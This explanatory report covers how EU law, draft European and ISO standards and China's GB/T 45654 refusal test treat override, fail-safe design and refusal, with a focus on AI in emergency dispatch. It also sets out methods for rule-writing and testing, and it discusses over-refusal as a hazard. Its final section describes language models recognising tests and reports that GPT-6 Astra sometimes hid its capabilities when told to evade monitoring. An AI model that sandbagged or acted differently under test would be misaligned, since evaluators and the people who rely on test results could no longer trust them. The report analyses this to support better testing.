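The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including some that handle emergency calls. Dispatch centres in the European Union that use these systems will soon have to follow the Act as well as their own rules for overriding or switching them off. Most of the requirements don't apply yet, and the technical standards that should explain how to meet them are late.

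### Stopping and overriding under the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
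- stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The Act doesn't define a safe state, so the developer has to work out what counts as one in each setting. For software that ranks patients waiting for an ambulance, hiding the ranking may be enough, because dispatchers can choose without it. Stopping a system that answers calls by itself leads to a safe state only if the calls then go to people and enough of them are on duty.

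Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives a person the means to stop the system, but doesn't require the system to stop by itself. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lets developers achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Recital 75 suggests safely interrupting a system when certain anomalies occur or when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. However, recitals only help to interpret the law, and both texts make fail-safe plans optional, so a developer could comply without one by showing that the system was robust in some other way.

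That flexibility makes sense for systems that have to keep running, but it makes the duty hard to enforce, because a developer and a regulator can disagree about how much resilience is possible. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and argues that standards and measurement methods need to connect the legal terms with machine learning research.

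Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act contain almost no numbers. Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Article 15 requires developers to declare their system's accuracy but sets no minimum. The European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* describes the law as a framework for keeping control of AI rather than a set of rigid rules.

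Deployers also have duties under Article 26. If a deployer has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities. Suspending a dispatch centre's system during a storm could itself be dangerous, so the centre can safely comply only if its staff have practised working without the AI.

### Which emergency systems are high-risk

*Annex III*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, to set priorities for dispatch, or to triage emergency patients. According to the recital reproduced on the same site, lawmakers included these systems because they make decisions in situations critical for people's lives, health and property.

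Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), as summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, having a person make the final decision doesn't change a system's classification. Software like the Swedish ranking tool would therefore be high-risk even though dispatchers can ignore it. Developers also can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. If one program transcribes calls, another scores them and a third ranks them, regulators would assess the three together.

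Some cases are less clear. An AI system on a non-emergency line has to recognise emergencies to transfer them, which looks like classifying emergency calls, even though the callers dialled a different number. A tool that only transcribes calls might qualify for the Act's exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. The developer would have to document why the tool qualifies before releasing it, and register it.

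A chatbot that tells residents which areas are under evacuation orders doesn't fit any of the emergency uses in Annex III. Articles 14 and 15 probably wouldn't apply to it, even though a wrong answer or a refusal could put someone in danger.

| System | How EU law covers it | High-risk requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks patients waiting for an ambulance | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
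| Insulin pump with an AI safety component | AI Act together with medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Walking robot with an AI safety component | Machinery law, to which the Commission must add matching requirements | 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless taxi or aircraft | Vehicle or aviation law, which must take the Act's requirements into account | Depends on those laws |
| Chatbot that answers questions about evacuation | Probably not high-risk | Does not apply |

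### The new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for products by a year. Lawmakers attributed the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A public dispatch centre that already uses a ranking tool could therefore have an extra 32 months. The practical deadline for some public emergency services is two years after the Act takes full effect, which European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, puts in 2028.

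The exemption lets centres keep using a useful tool before its paperwork is ready. It also gives developers a reason to avoid major changes. If redesigning the fallback counted as a significant change, the improved version would have to meet every requirement immediately, while the old version could stay in use.

### A new EU rule on refusal

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also contained something close to a duty to refuse. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A developer can break the ban without intending its system for this purpose, if the system foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material and the developer hasn't put "reasonable and adequate" safeguards in place.

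The European Union lists refusal training as one possible safeguard, alongside filters, data cleaning and monitoring for abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. The law sets no required refusal rate and no limit on over-refusal.

The ban exempts intimate images if the person shown consents. It also allows medical professionals to generate them for diagnosis or treatment when a patient can't consent, for instance in an emergency. For child sexual abuse material, it has exceptions for criminal investigations and for testing a system's safeguards, where national law permits. A model can't verify any of this from a prompt, so developers who want to serve these users will need identity checks or separate access, as in cyber security.

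### The state of the European standards

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting. A developer that follows one of these standards is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, but only once the Official Journal cites the standard.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status sheet from Luxembourg, showed in July that only one of the main standards for the AI Act was finished. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, lists that standard as in force since 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's drafts on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), and logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May.

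| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted in July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, out for comment from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, out for comment from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft, German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |

The finished standard covers how a company organises its work. It could help a company keep good records of a fail-safe plan, but it does not test whether the plan works.

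The draft on human oversight matters most for escalation. The German standards body sells it for at least €105.20, but the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is public. It includes these subjects:

- the time within which a person has to react;
- cases where real-time human intervention is technically impossible;
- overload and conflict;
- testing for automation bias;
- limits on residual risk where the developer relies on the deployer's oversight measures;
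- functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving to a safe state.

These are the right subjects. San Francisco's blackout showed what can happen when a company doesn't plan for overloaded operators, and the heading on residual risk suggests a limit on how far developers can rely on deployers to have enough staff. But it isn't clear from a heading whether the clause sets a maximum reaction time or requires the developer to choose one. The second is more likely, because DIN says the document isn't specific to any sector, and one figure could hardly suit both an ambulance service and a university admissions office. The clause on safe states is also short, since it starts on page 23 and the next main clause starts on page 24.

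The draft European standards offer even less support for Article 15's fail-safe plans. None of the main drafts on Portail Qualité's list has robustness or fail-safe design in its title, although the risk management standard may cover some of this.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that delayed AI standards could skip the final vote if the comment stage ended with a positive result. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this procedure exceptional and temporary. Comments have to wait for the next version, so if an ambulance service pointed out that a clause on overload wouldn't work in a storm, the first edition could still appear unchanged. According to the law firm CMS, members of the drafting committee warned that the faster process could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.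 But further delay would also cause problems, because developers have to comply from December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

### IEEE 7009 and the ISO/IEC documents

IEEE 7009, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is the published standard for measuring how safely an autonomous system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. According to its public abstract in StandICT.eu's catalogue, it also covers certification and gives instructions for improving a system that performs badly. The abstract gives no pass mark, time limit or list of triggers.

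The scale could help a dispatch centre compare products. The centre would still have to decide what score it needs and check that the test used the right safe state. A call-answering system that shuts down cleanly after a fault might score well on a test of the software alone, but callers would get no help if nobody else took their calls.

ISO and IEC have approached the problem through functional safety, the discipline behind IEC 61508. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers three ways of using AI in safety-critical equipment:

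| Use of AI | Example |
|---|---|
| AI performs part of the safety function | A learned detector keeps a car still when someone is underneath it |
| A conventional safety function protects equipment that AI controls | A simple monitor and backup controller take over from a drone's neural network |
| AI helps engineers to design a safety function | A language model drafts code for the drone's monitor |

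The second use, which includes runtime assurance, is the easiest to certify. The first is harder because IEC 61508 recommends against AI in safety-critical software, even though conventional programs may be unable to recognise a trapped person.

TR 5469 doesn't resolve this conflict because it is a technical report, which provides guidance and best practices but no mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko Digital. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, in several parts. Part 2 will give guidance on terminology, risk factors, methods and system designs, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will give examples, and its latest comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The series was still in development in July.

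DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists a November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 42105, which will cover human oversight. Its title describes it only as guidance, so it is unlikely to specify how quickly an operator must respond.

### China's numerical test for refusal

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets numerical requirements for refusal, which European lawmakers have not done. Clause 5.2 requires AI systems to refuse obviously extreme or illegal requests and answer all others.

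The "T" means the standard is recommended, but it still has practical weight because it supports the registration and testing of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The American editors of the English translation think it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given that competition in China is fierce and companies release new models rapidly.

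Appendix B, which is for reference, describes how to test clause 5.2:

| | Questions to refuse | Questions to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size of the bank | 500 | 500 |
| Topics | 17 risks, including subversion, terrorism, pornography and discrimination | 13 subjects, including China's political system, history, customs and health |
| Minimum per topic | 20 | 20 |
| Updates | At least monthly | At least monthly |
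| Minimum sample for each test | 300 | 300 |
| Pass mark | The model refuses at least 95% | The model refuses no more than 5% |

Each question bank must cover every language and type of output that the service offers. With samples of 300 questions, a model passes if it answers no more than 15 that it should refuse and refuses no more than 15 that it should answer. Samples of this size give only a rough estimate of the true error rates.

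The second question bank tests for over-refusal, and monthly updates make it harder for developers to train a model to pass a fixed set of questions. But the standard is written for both service providers and outside assessors, so a company may be able to choose the questions for its own test.

A larger problem is that the standard doesn't define refusal. Suppose a user asks how extremists recruit teenagers, and the model describes the warning signs but leaves out the recruiting methods. One assessor could count this safe completion as a refusal and another as an answer. A test that sorts replies into refusals and answers needs a rule for partial answers like this one.

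A separate test of content requires at least 90% of replies to be free of 31 risks. For sensitive services such as medical information and psychological counselling, these risks include content that "cannot help the user". A stock refusal to someone seeking counselling could arguably count as unsafe for this reason, although the standard doesn't give that example. Treating unhelpfulness as a safety problem is a useful idea for emergency services.

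The standard also covers users who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" material. Providers must announce a limit in advance and take measures, such as suspending the service, when a user reaches it. Providers choose the limit themselves, and the clause doesn't require them to refer the user to a person, even if the user seems to be in danger.

### Specialised models

Appendix B lets assessors adjust the test for a model built for a specific field. If the model doesn't cover a subject, they may remove that subject from the bank of questions to answer, but the bank of questions to refuse should then cover it. A model that advises on flood defences could therefore pass by refusing questions about history or customs that a general chatbot has to answer.

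This is a rare numerical refusal test in which the questions change with the setting but the 95% and 5% limits stay the same. It takes little effort to apply, and under it a specialised model benefits from staying within the field that its developer has tested.

The test could also do serious harm in an emergency. Health is one of the 13 subjects, so if the flood model doesn't cover it, the test would reward the model for refusing a question about chest pain from someone trapped by the water. The appendix doesn't require the model to give the ambulance number. Clause 5.2 conflicts with this, because it requires an answer to every question that isn't extreme, and a question about chest pain isn't. A better test would have a third bank, for urgent questions outside the model's field, which the model would pass only if it directed the user to help.

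### Whose values the questions reflect

The questions to refuse must cover incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, and attempts to undermine national unity and social stability. Some of this would be lawful political speech in many countries. The second bank, which holds questions the model should not refuse, offers some protection because a model that refused every question about China's political system could fail. But a question about a protest could go into either bank, depending on whether the person sorting it considers it a request for history or a threat to stability.

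Any refusal standard reflects its authors' values. The EU's ban on intimate images puts the consent of the person depicted above the freedom of the person making the image, and OpenAI's Model Spec sets its own red lines. These choices differ greatly in how much legitimate speech they restrict and in whether citizens can challenge them. Readers can't tell any of this from a refusal rate of 95%, so anyone who publishes such a rate should also publish the categories tested and, where safe, sample questions.

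A European fire agency could use China's format of two question banks, with the same pass marks, but without the political categories. It would need to consult residents and emergency staff about the questions, because the choice of questions determines what counts as a mistake.

### The instruments compared

The table also includes two sets of vehicle rules from earlier sections: UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) and California's law on emergency access to driverless vehicles. A dash marks an empty cell. For IEEE 7009, a dash means the public abstract has nothing under that heading.

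| Instrument | Trigger | Required response | Deadline | Numerical limit | Variation with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | — | People can override the system or halt it in a safe state | — | Two people confirm a biometric match | Oversight must suit the risk, autonomy and context |
| AI Act, Article 15 and recital 75 | Anomalies or operation outside set boundaries, as examples | Resilience to faults, possibly through a fail-safe plan | — | — | Robustness must be "appropriate" |
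| AI Act, Article 5, on sexual material | Foreseeable production of banned material | Safeguards that reliably prevent it | — | — | Consent, medical need and some official uses |
| IEEE 7009 | — | Measure how safely the system fails, and improve it if necessary | — | A scale without a stated pass mark | — |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | — | — | — | — | Guidance for three uses of AI |
| GB/T 45654-2025, clause 5.2 and Appendix B | An obviously extreme question, or one that obviously induces illegal or "unhealthy" content | Refuse, and answer everything else | — | Refuse at least 95% of one bank and at most 5% of the other | Specialised models refuse subjects outside their field |
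| UN Regulation No. 185 | The system can't continue driving | Hand over to a ready user or reach a mitigated risk condition | Left to the manufacturer's safety case | Left to the manufacturer's safety case | Depends on whether there is a fallback user |
| California's vehicle law | A call or geofencing message from an emergency official | Answer the call, or direct the fleet to leave or avoid the area | 30 seconds for calls, two minutes for directions | — | Heavy commercial vehicles need no voice link |

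Of the laws and standards in the table, only California's law sets fixed deadlines, and only the Chinese standard limits errors in both directions. Both have a narrow subject. Californian lawmakers could choose 30 seconds because their law deals with one kind of machine and one kind of caller, whereas the AI Act also covers exam marking, credit scoring and border control. A general law can reasonably leave the numbers to people who know each sector, but the draft European standard on oversight isn't specific to any sector either, so emergency services may have to write their own.

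A caller could be left waiting on an AI-answered emergency line without the deployer breaking any time limit in the AI Act. From December 2027, Article 14 will require that staff be able to stop such a system, but it doesn't specify how soon a person must then take the call.

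## Writing and testing requirements that change with context

A county that wants a time limit on its AI-answered emergency line will have to write one itself. A single limit won't work, because 30 seconds is a long wait for a resident who can see smoke but makes no difference to a planner working on next year's evacuation plan. Rule-writers can handle such differences in four ways, by describing the conditions a system is meant for, turning unsafe actions into constraints, requiring more rigour where the risk is higher, and writing exceptions in a form that software can check.

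### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system should work. California DMV (2023) approved a narrow one when it let Mercedes-Benz sell cars with Drive Pilot, a system that drives by itself while a person stays ready to take over. Drive Pilot may operate only on certain highways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour. The permit excludes construction zones, flooded roads, heavy rain and heavy fog.

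The California DMV's 2026 rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require manufacturers to certify that their vehicles can't drive themselves outside their operational design domain. Manufacturers must also describe how a vehicle recognises weather that should make it stop, and how it reacts when it is outside the domain.

An operating domain protects people only from conditions that its writers anticipated. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) lists Waymo's approved conditions as all hours, all speeds and all weather. The entry doesn't mention working traffic lights or available operators, so it did not exclude the San Francisco blackout. If a system depends on people, its domain should require that they be available.

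Railway engineers now use operational design domains too, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes them for AI in general. It argues that nobody can properly assess the risks of a general-purpose model without one, because the model has too many possible uses. A county chatbot's domain might be evacuation questions, in English or Spanish, from people inside the county, with road data no more than ten minutes old.

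Software can check the age of the data, but other limits are harder to specify. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often use learned models because they can't fully specify the operating conditions, and that the limits of the system don't always match the limits of the training data. A resident's question could satisfy every condition on the county's list and still be unlike anything the model was trained on.

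### Turning an unsafe action into a constraint

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous behaviour in systems where every part may be working as designed. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply it to systems that contain AI. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, and the hazards (states of the system) that could lead to them.
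2. Map who or what controls the system, the actions they can take and the feedback they get.
3. Identify the actions that would be unsafe, and in what context.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

*Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives the example of a car's computer that shifts into park while the car is moving. The same command is harmless in a stationary car, so the description of the unsafe action has to include the context. Reversing the description gives the constraint that the computer must not shift into park while the car is moving.

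An article by Google's reliability engineers for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, describes a Google program that automatically reduces a service's quota of computing resources if the service keeps using less than its share. Cutting a quota below what the service needs is unsafe, so the constraint forbids it. In 2021, faulty data made a critical service appear to use far less than it did, and the program calculated a quota that was much too small. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could intervene, but the system never notified anyone of the pending cut, and the default was to go ahead if nobody objected. When the delay ended, the cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

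STPA recognises four kinds of unsafe action. Applied to a system that advises residents on evacuation routes, they might produce these constraints:

| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary action doesn't happen | A resident in the evacuation zone asks for a route and gets none | The system shall give the route in the sheriff's current order |
| The action is wrong | The system names a closed road | The system shall not name a road on the closure list |
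| The action comes at the wrong time | News of a closure arrives after residents have set off | The system shall alert everyone who received the route within one minute of a closure |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The system repeats an order that the sheriff has withdrawn | The system shall stop giving the route within one minute of a withdrawal |

The first row treats a missing answer as a hazard in its own right, which many chatbot tests don't.

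Google reports that its analyses took weeks of engineers' time each and found hundreds of scenarios, though the article doesn't compare STPA with other methods on the same systems. The results also depend on who does the work. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a typical AI company and acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly have found different hazards. A county could have two teams analyse the system separately and compare the hazards they find.

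Some constraints are too vague for software to enforce. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) applies STPA to an agent that manages a calendar. In the paper's example, the agent moves a work meeting that clashes with the user's medical appointment, and its email to a colleague reveals what the treatment is for. Software can't reliably judge whether an email contains "private information", so the researchers label each event's details as private to its attendees, and separate software blocks any email that would send those details to anyone else.

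Their scheme sorts actions into four groups, which would also suit evacuation advice:

- **Block:** naming a road on the closure list.
- **Require:** stating when the sheriff issued the order.
- **Allow:** repeating a current order.
- **Confirm:** suggesting any other route, which needs a dispatcher's approval.

An automated search of a formal model of the calendar agent found leaks when the rules were absent and none when they were in place. The search covered only sequences of limited length, and the result depends on correct labels. The evacuation system won't block a closed road that nobody has added to the list.

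### Integrity levels

Some functions need stronger evidence than others. Levy and Perl explain that aviation engineers set the acceptable failure rate of each function according to how critical it is. A passenger's entertainment screen can fail far more often than the flight controls without endangering anyone.

The four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508 work in a similar way. At level 1, a safety function that is needed no more than about once a year must fail on fewer than 1 in 10 of those occasions. Each further level cuts the limit tenfold, to 1 in 10,000 at level 4. The level applies to a function, not the whole product, so one language model could need different levels for different jobs. A county might accept one wrong route in 100 in a draft that the roads department will check, but only one in 1,000 in advice sent straight to residents.

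### Rules with exceptions

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules take the form "when X then Y unless Z". According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), they govern how a system responds to particular conditions, not its overall goals.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give an example from a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules were:

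- When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls emergency support within two minutes.
- When the robot finds the user on the floor, it calls emergency support within four minutes, unless the user doesn't agree. In that case, it must not call for four minutes.

Each rule is reasonable alone. But suppose the user falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The first rule requires a call by the third minute, and the second forbids any call until the fourth. Software that searches for such conflicts found this one. (The paper's table gives the ban as four minutes and its text as three, but the rules conflict either way.)

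The researchers shortened the ban to one minute, which leaves the robot time to meet the smoke alarm's deadline. The shorter ban could still delay a call about a fire by up to a minute, so their design for the working robot also gives the smoke alarm priority over the ban.

A second tool showed that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious user, who can't agree to the call. The researchers call this kind of fault over-restrictiveness, and it closely resembles over-refusal. The revised rule applies the ban only if the user is responsive, so the robot needs a way to check, such as asking "Are you okay?" and listening for a reply.

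Software can detect conflicts between values that it can't resolve. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a health monitor with a rule that requires it to notify a caregiver when a high-risk patient asks to stop monitoring. Another rule blocks the notification if the patient asks for privacy and doesn't consent to the caregiver being told. The researchers leave such choices to the people affected, who should record their decision and their reasons.

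### A clause for four contexts

A rule-writer can combine these tools in a clause with seven fields. The version below is an illustration and doesn't come from any published standard. It covers one function, advice on evacuation routes. Planners use the system at their desks, while residents use an app that stores the sheriff's latest order on their phones.

| Field | Planning | Live response, staff available | Live response, link down | Training exercise |
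|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | No emergency is in force and the user is a logged-in planner | The county has declared an emergency, the app can reach its server and dispatchers are on duty | The app has had no contact with the server for 60 seconds | A trainer has started an exercise for listed accounts |
| Trigger | A route, capacity or weight limit has no current source | Road data is over ten minutes old, or no order covers the resident's location | Any question about a route | As in live response |
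| Response | Leave a visible blank and name the office that can fill it | Connect the resident to a dispatcher, and show the latest order meanwhile | Show the stored order with its age, and warn that roads may have closed since | As in live response, but messages reach only the listed accounts |
| Deadline | Before the draft goes for approval | Five seconds for the order, 30 seconds for a dispatcher | Five seconds | As in live response |
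| Default if nobody replies | The blank stays, and nobody can approve that part of the plan | Add the order's age and a warning, and keep the resident's place in the queue | The response above, while the app keeps trying to reconnect | As in live response |
| Who may override | The office responsible for the missing fact | The sheriff or incident commander | An official at the scene | The trainer, or anyone who reports a real emergency |
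| Record kept | Source, date and approver | Question, reply, age of the data and waiting time | The same, on the phone until the link returns | The same, plus any faults the trainer introduced |

The planner gets a blank because they can phone the roads department for the missing information. A resident without a signal can't call and still has to choose a road, so they get an old order.

The clause is long for a single function. A county with 20 functions would have to fill in and test 560 cells, so it should add a context only if it changes the right response.

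### A conflict between two of the rules

Suppose the county had started with two simpler rules for residents:

- When a resident asks for a route, the system shall give the route in the sheriff's order within five seconds.
- When road data is over ten minutes old, the system shall not give a route unless a dispatcher confirms it.

If the link goes down, the data is soon more than ten minutes old and no dispatcher can confirm the routes. The first rule then requires an answer that the second forbids. Dropping the second rule would let the system present old routes as current even when a dispatcher was free to check them, while dropping the first would leave residents without an answer.

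The county can resolve the conflict by putting the responses in a fixed order:

1. If the road data is current and an order covers the resident's location, give the route in the order.
2. Otherwise, if the app can reach the server, connect the resident to a dispatcher and show any stored order with its age.
3. Otherwise, if the phone has a stored order, show it with its age and a warning.
4. Otherwise, show the county's fixed evacuation map and tell the resident to follow officials and local radio.

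*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) recommends writing rules in "if, then, else" form because "unless" has more than one meaning in ordinary language. Exactly one line of such a rule applies in any situation. If the rule has several exceptions, their order shows which one takes priority. The paper's example is a care robot that opens the curtains if the user is dressed and leaves them closed if not, but opens them anyway if an undressed user is highly distressed.

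### How the system learns its context

A system can determine its context from three sources: the account or channel a person is using, an official declaration, and its own measurements. The planner's login identifies planning work, and the county has to declare an emergency. The app has to detect a lost link itself, because an announcement might need that link to reach it. It should therefore switch to the requirements in the third column whenever the server's regular signal stops arriving, just as a railway signal turns red when its relay loses current. It should switch even if it never received an emergency declaration, since the link may have failed before one could arrive.

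California's geofencing rules, for example, let officials declare a change of context. Under the California DMV's definition, the official who sends a geofencing message sets how long it applies, and it then lapses unless the official extends it. Automatic expiry makes sense for a street closure, because one that an official forgot to lift would otherwise keep vehicles out indefinitely. It would be dangerous for an evacuation, because the system could return to planning while the fire was still burning. An emergency declaration should stay in force until someone ends it, with regular reminders to the duty officer.

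Wrongly declaring an emergency does much less harm than missing one. A false declaration sends some residents to a dispatcher unnecessarily, while a missed emergency may leave people near a fire with no help from the app. Many people, including any dispatcher on duty, should therefore be able to declare an emergency, but only the incident commander should be able to end it. Carlucci and colleagues found the opposite pattern in AI companies' published safety frameworks and related documents, which named someone who could expand a model's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. The companies may still have someone internally who can.

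The system also needs to detect when a declaration is wrong. If a resident reports smoke behind the house when no emergency has been declared, the system should treat that conversation as live and tell them to call 911. If several residents in one area report smoke within ten minutes, it should alert the duty officer. People would gain little by lying about smoke, because the live response only gives them public information and directs them to a dispatcher. A message that changes the context for the whole county needs stronger protection, such as a digital signature that software can check.

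An exercise can cause a false alarm if someone mistakes it for a real emergency. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. Under the clause above, exercise messages can't reach residents even if a participant believes the emergency is real. The exercise should also end automatically at a set time, or immediately if the county declares a real emergency.

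### What a test result can prove

Suppose testers give a system 300 requests that it should refuse, and it refuses 285. That is 95%, the pass mark in China's GB/T 45654-2025. But the 95% confidence interval for the true refusal rate runs from about 92% to 97%. A system with a true rate of 93% would still pass about one test in ten. If its developer could run the test five times with fresh questions and report the best result, the chance of a pass would be about 40%. A rule with a pass mark should therefore require developers to report every attempt.

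Rare failures need far more cases. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Failure rate to rule out | Matching IEC 61508 level | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 29 |
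| 1 in 100 | 2 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 29,956 |

To show that a system meets a failure limit of 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 if they accept one. Passing such a test isn't enough for a product to earn an IEC 61508 level, because the standard also sets requirements for how engineers design and check the product.

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. If testers write 300 questions and reword each one ten times, the 3,000 prompts may give little more information than the original 300. If the versions of each question always passed or failed together, the result would support a limit of only 1 in 100. But Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to a prompt's form switched leading models between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time, so testers should include rewordings. They should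 still count the underlying situations when they calculate confidence.

The test cases also have to represent the conditions of use. Suppose only 30 of 3,000 test questions come from people close to a fire, and the system fails on 5% of those and none of the others. It has about a 21% chance of passing all 3,000. On the day of a fire, nearly every question would come from someone close to it, and the system would fail about one resident in 20. The county should therefore test each context separately. With four contexts and a failure limit of 1 in 1,000 for each, that takes about 12,000 cases.

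*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can list every situation a vehicle might meet, and calls instead for test cases that cover all the essential scenarios in the domain. The county should draw its test cases from the logs of past fires as well as from what its planners can imagine. Residents under stress misspell street names, leave out their location and ask two things at once.

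### Fault injection and overload drills

Ordinary test questions rarely exercise a fallback, because the system is working normally when it receives them. In fault injection, testers cause a fault on purpose and observe the response. For the county's app, they might try the following:

| Fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The road data stops changing, but the connection stays open | The system treats the data as old after ten minutes |
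| The link drops halfway through a reply | The stored order appears within five seconds |
| The phone's clock is an hour slow | The app doesn't present an old order as new |
| Two orders arrive in the wrong sequence | The app keeps the one the sheriff issued later |
| A dispatcher accepts a call but never speaks | The default applies after 30 seconds |
| A real declaration arrives during an exercise | The exercise ends and residents get the real order |

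The first and third faults are the most likely to escape notice, since nothing visibly breaks. Testers should also combine faults, because a wildfire can slow the network and burn a road sensor at the same time. These six faults make 15 pairs, which is few enough to test every pair.

An overload drill checks what happens when one cause produces many requests, as the San Francisco blackout did. Suppose 600 residents need a dispatcher within ten minutes, and ten dispatchers take 90 seconds per call. They can answer about 67 calls in that time, so roughly nine residents in ten will get the default first. The county should test the default at least as thoroughly as the dispatchers' response. The drill should also run long enough for a queue to build up, because a five-minute test may end before serious delays begin.

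### Retesting after an update

A new version of a model can lose abilities the old one had. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) recommends deciding in advance which changes require a new evaluation. Otherwise, the people who want to release an update will also decide whether it needs testing. California takes this approach with driverless cars. A company that wants to amend the operating conditions on its permit has to submit an updated safety case and, for most cars, test for at least 25,000 miles under the new conditions.

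The county could use a rule like this:

- After any change to the model or its instructions, repeat all the tests for live response.
- After a change to the road data or the sheriff's documents, repeat the tests that use them.
- After a change to the app's design, repeat the fault tests and hold an overload drill.

If the old version passed 3,000 cases without a failure and the new one fails two of them, the upper limit that the tests support for the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 480. The county could fix both faults, but it would then need fresh cases, because passing the same 3,000 after a repair shows little about how the system handles other questions.

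Full retesting is expensive, and *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with railways, warns that revising an operational design domain after retraining is slow and costly. A county might put off a useful update to avoid the work. It can reduce the cost by automating the tests and by asking its supplier to keep the old version available until testing is finished. It should also run a small set of questions every day, in case the supplier changes the model without notice.

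### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a system behaves the same in tests as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because they contained software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. This came to light after researchers measured the exhaust of moving cars.

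Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Test questions are often tidier than real ones, and they may mention invented places or arrive in the middle of the night. A model that notices these signs might be more careful than usual, or might hide what it can do. GPT-6 Astra sometimes hid what it could do, mostly in tests where it was told to evade monitoring.

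A rule that varies with context can make this worse, because the context field may reveal the test. The word "exercise" in the model's input, for example, indicates that nobody is in danger. The county should give the model the same information in an exercise as in a live response, and use separate software to keep the messages from reaching residents. That software can still add an exercise label to participants' screens after the model has replied.

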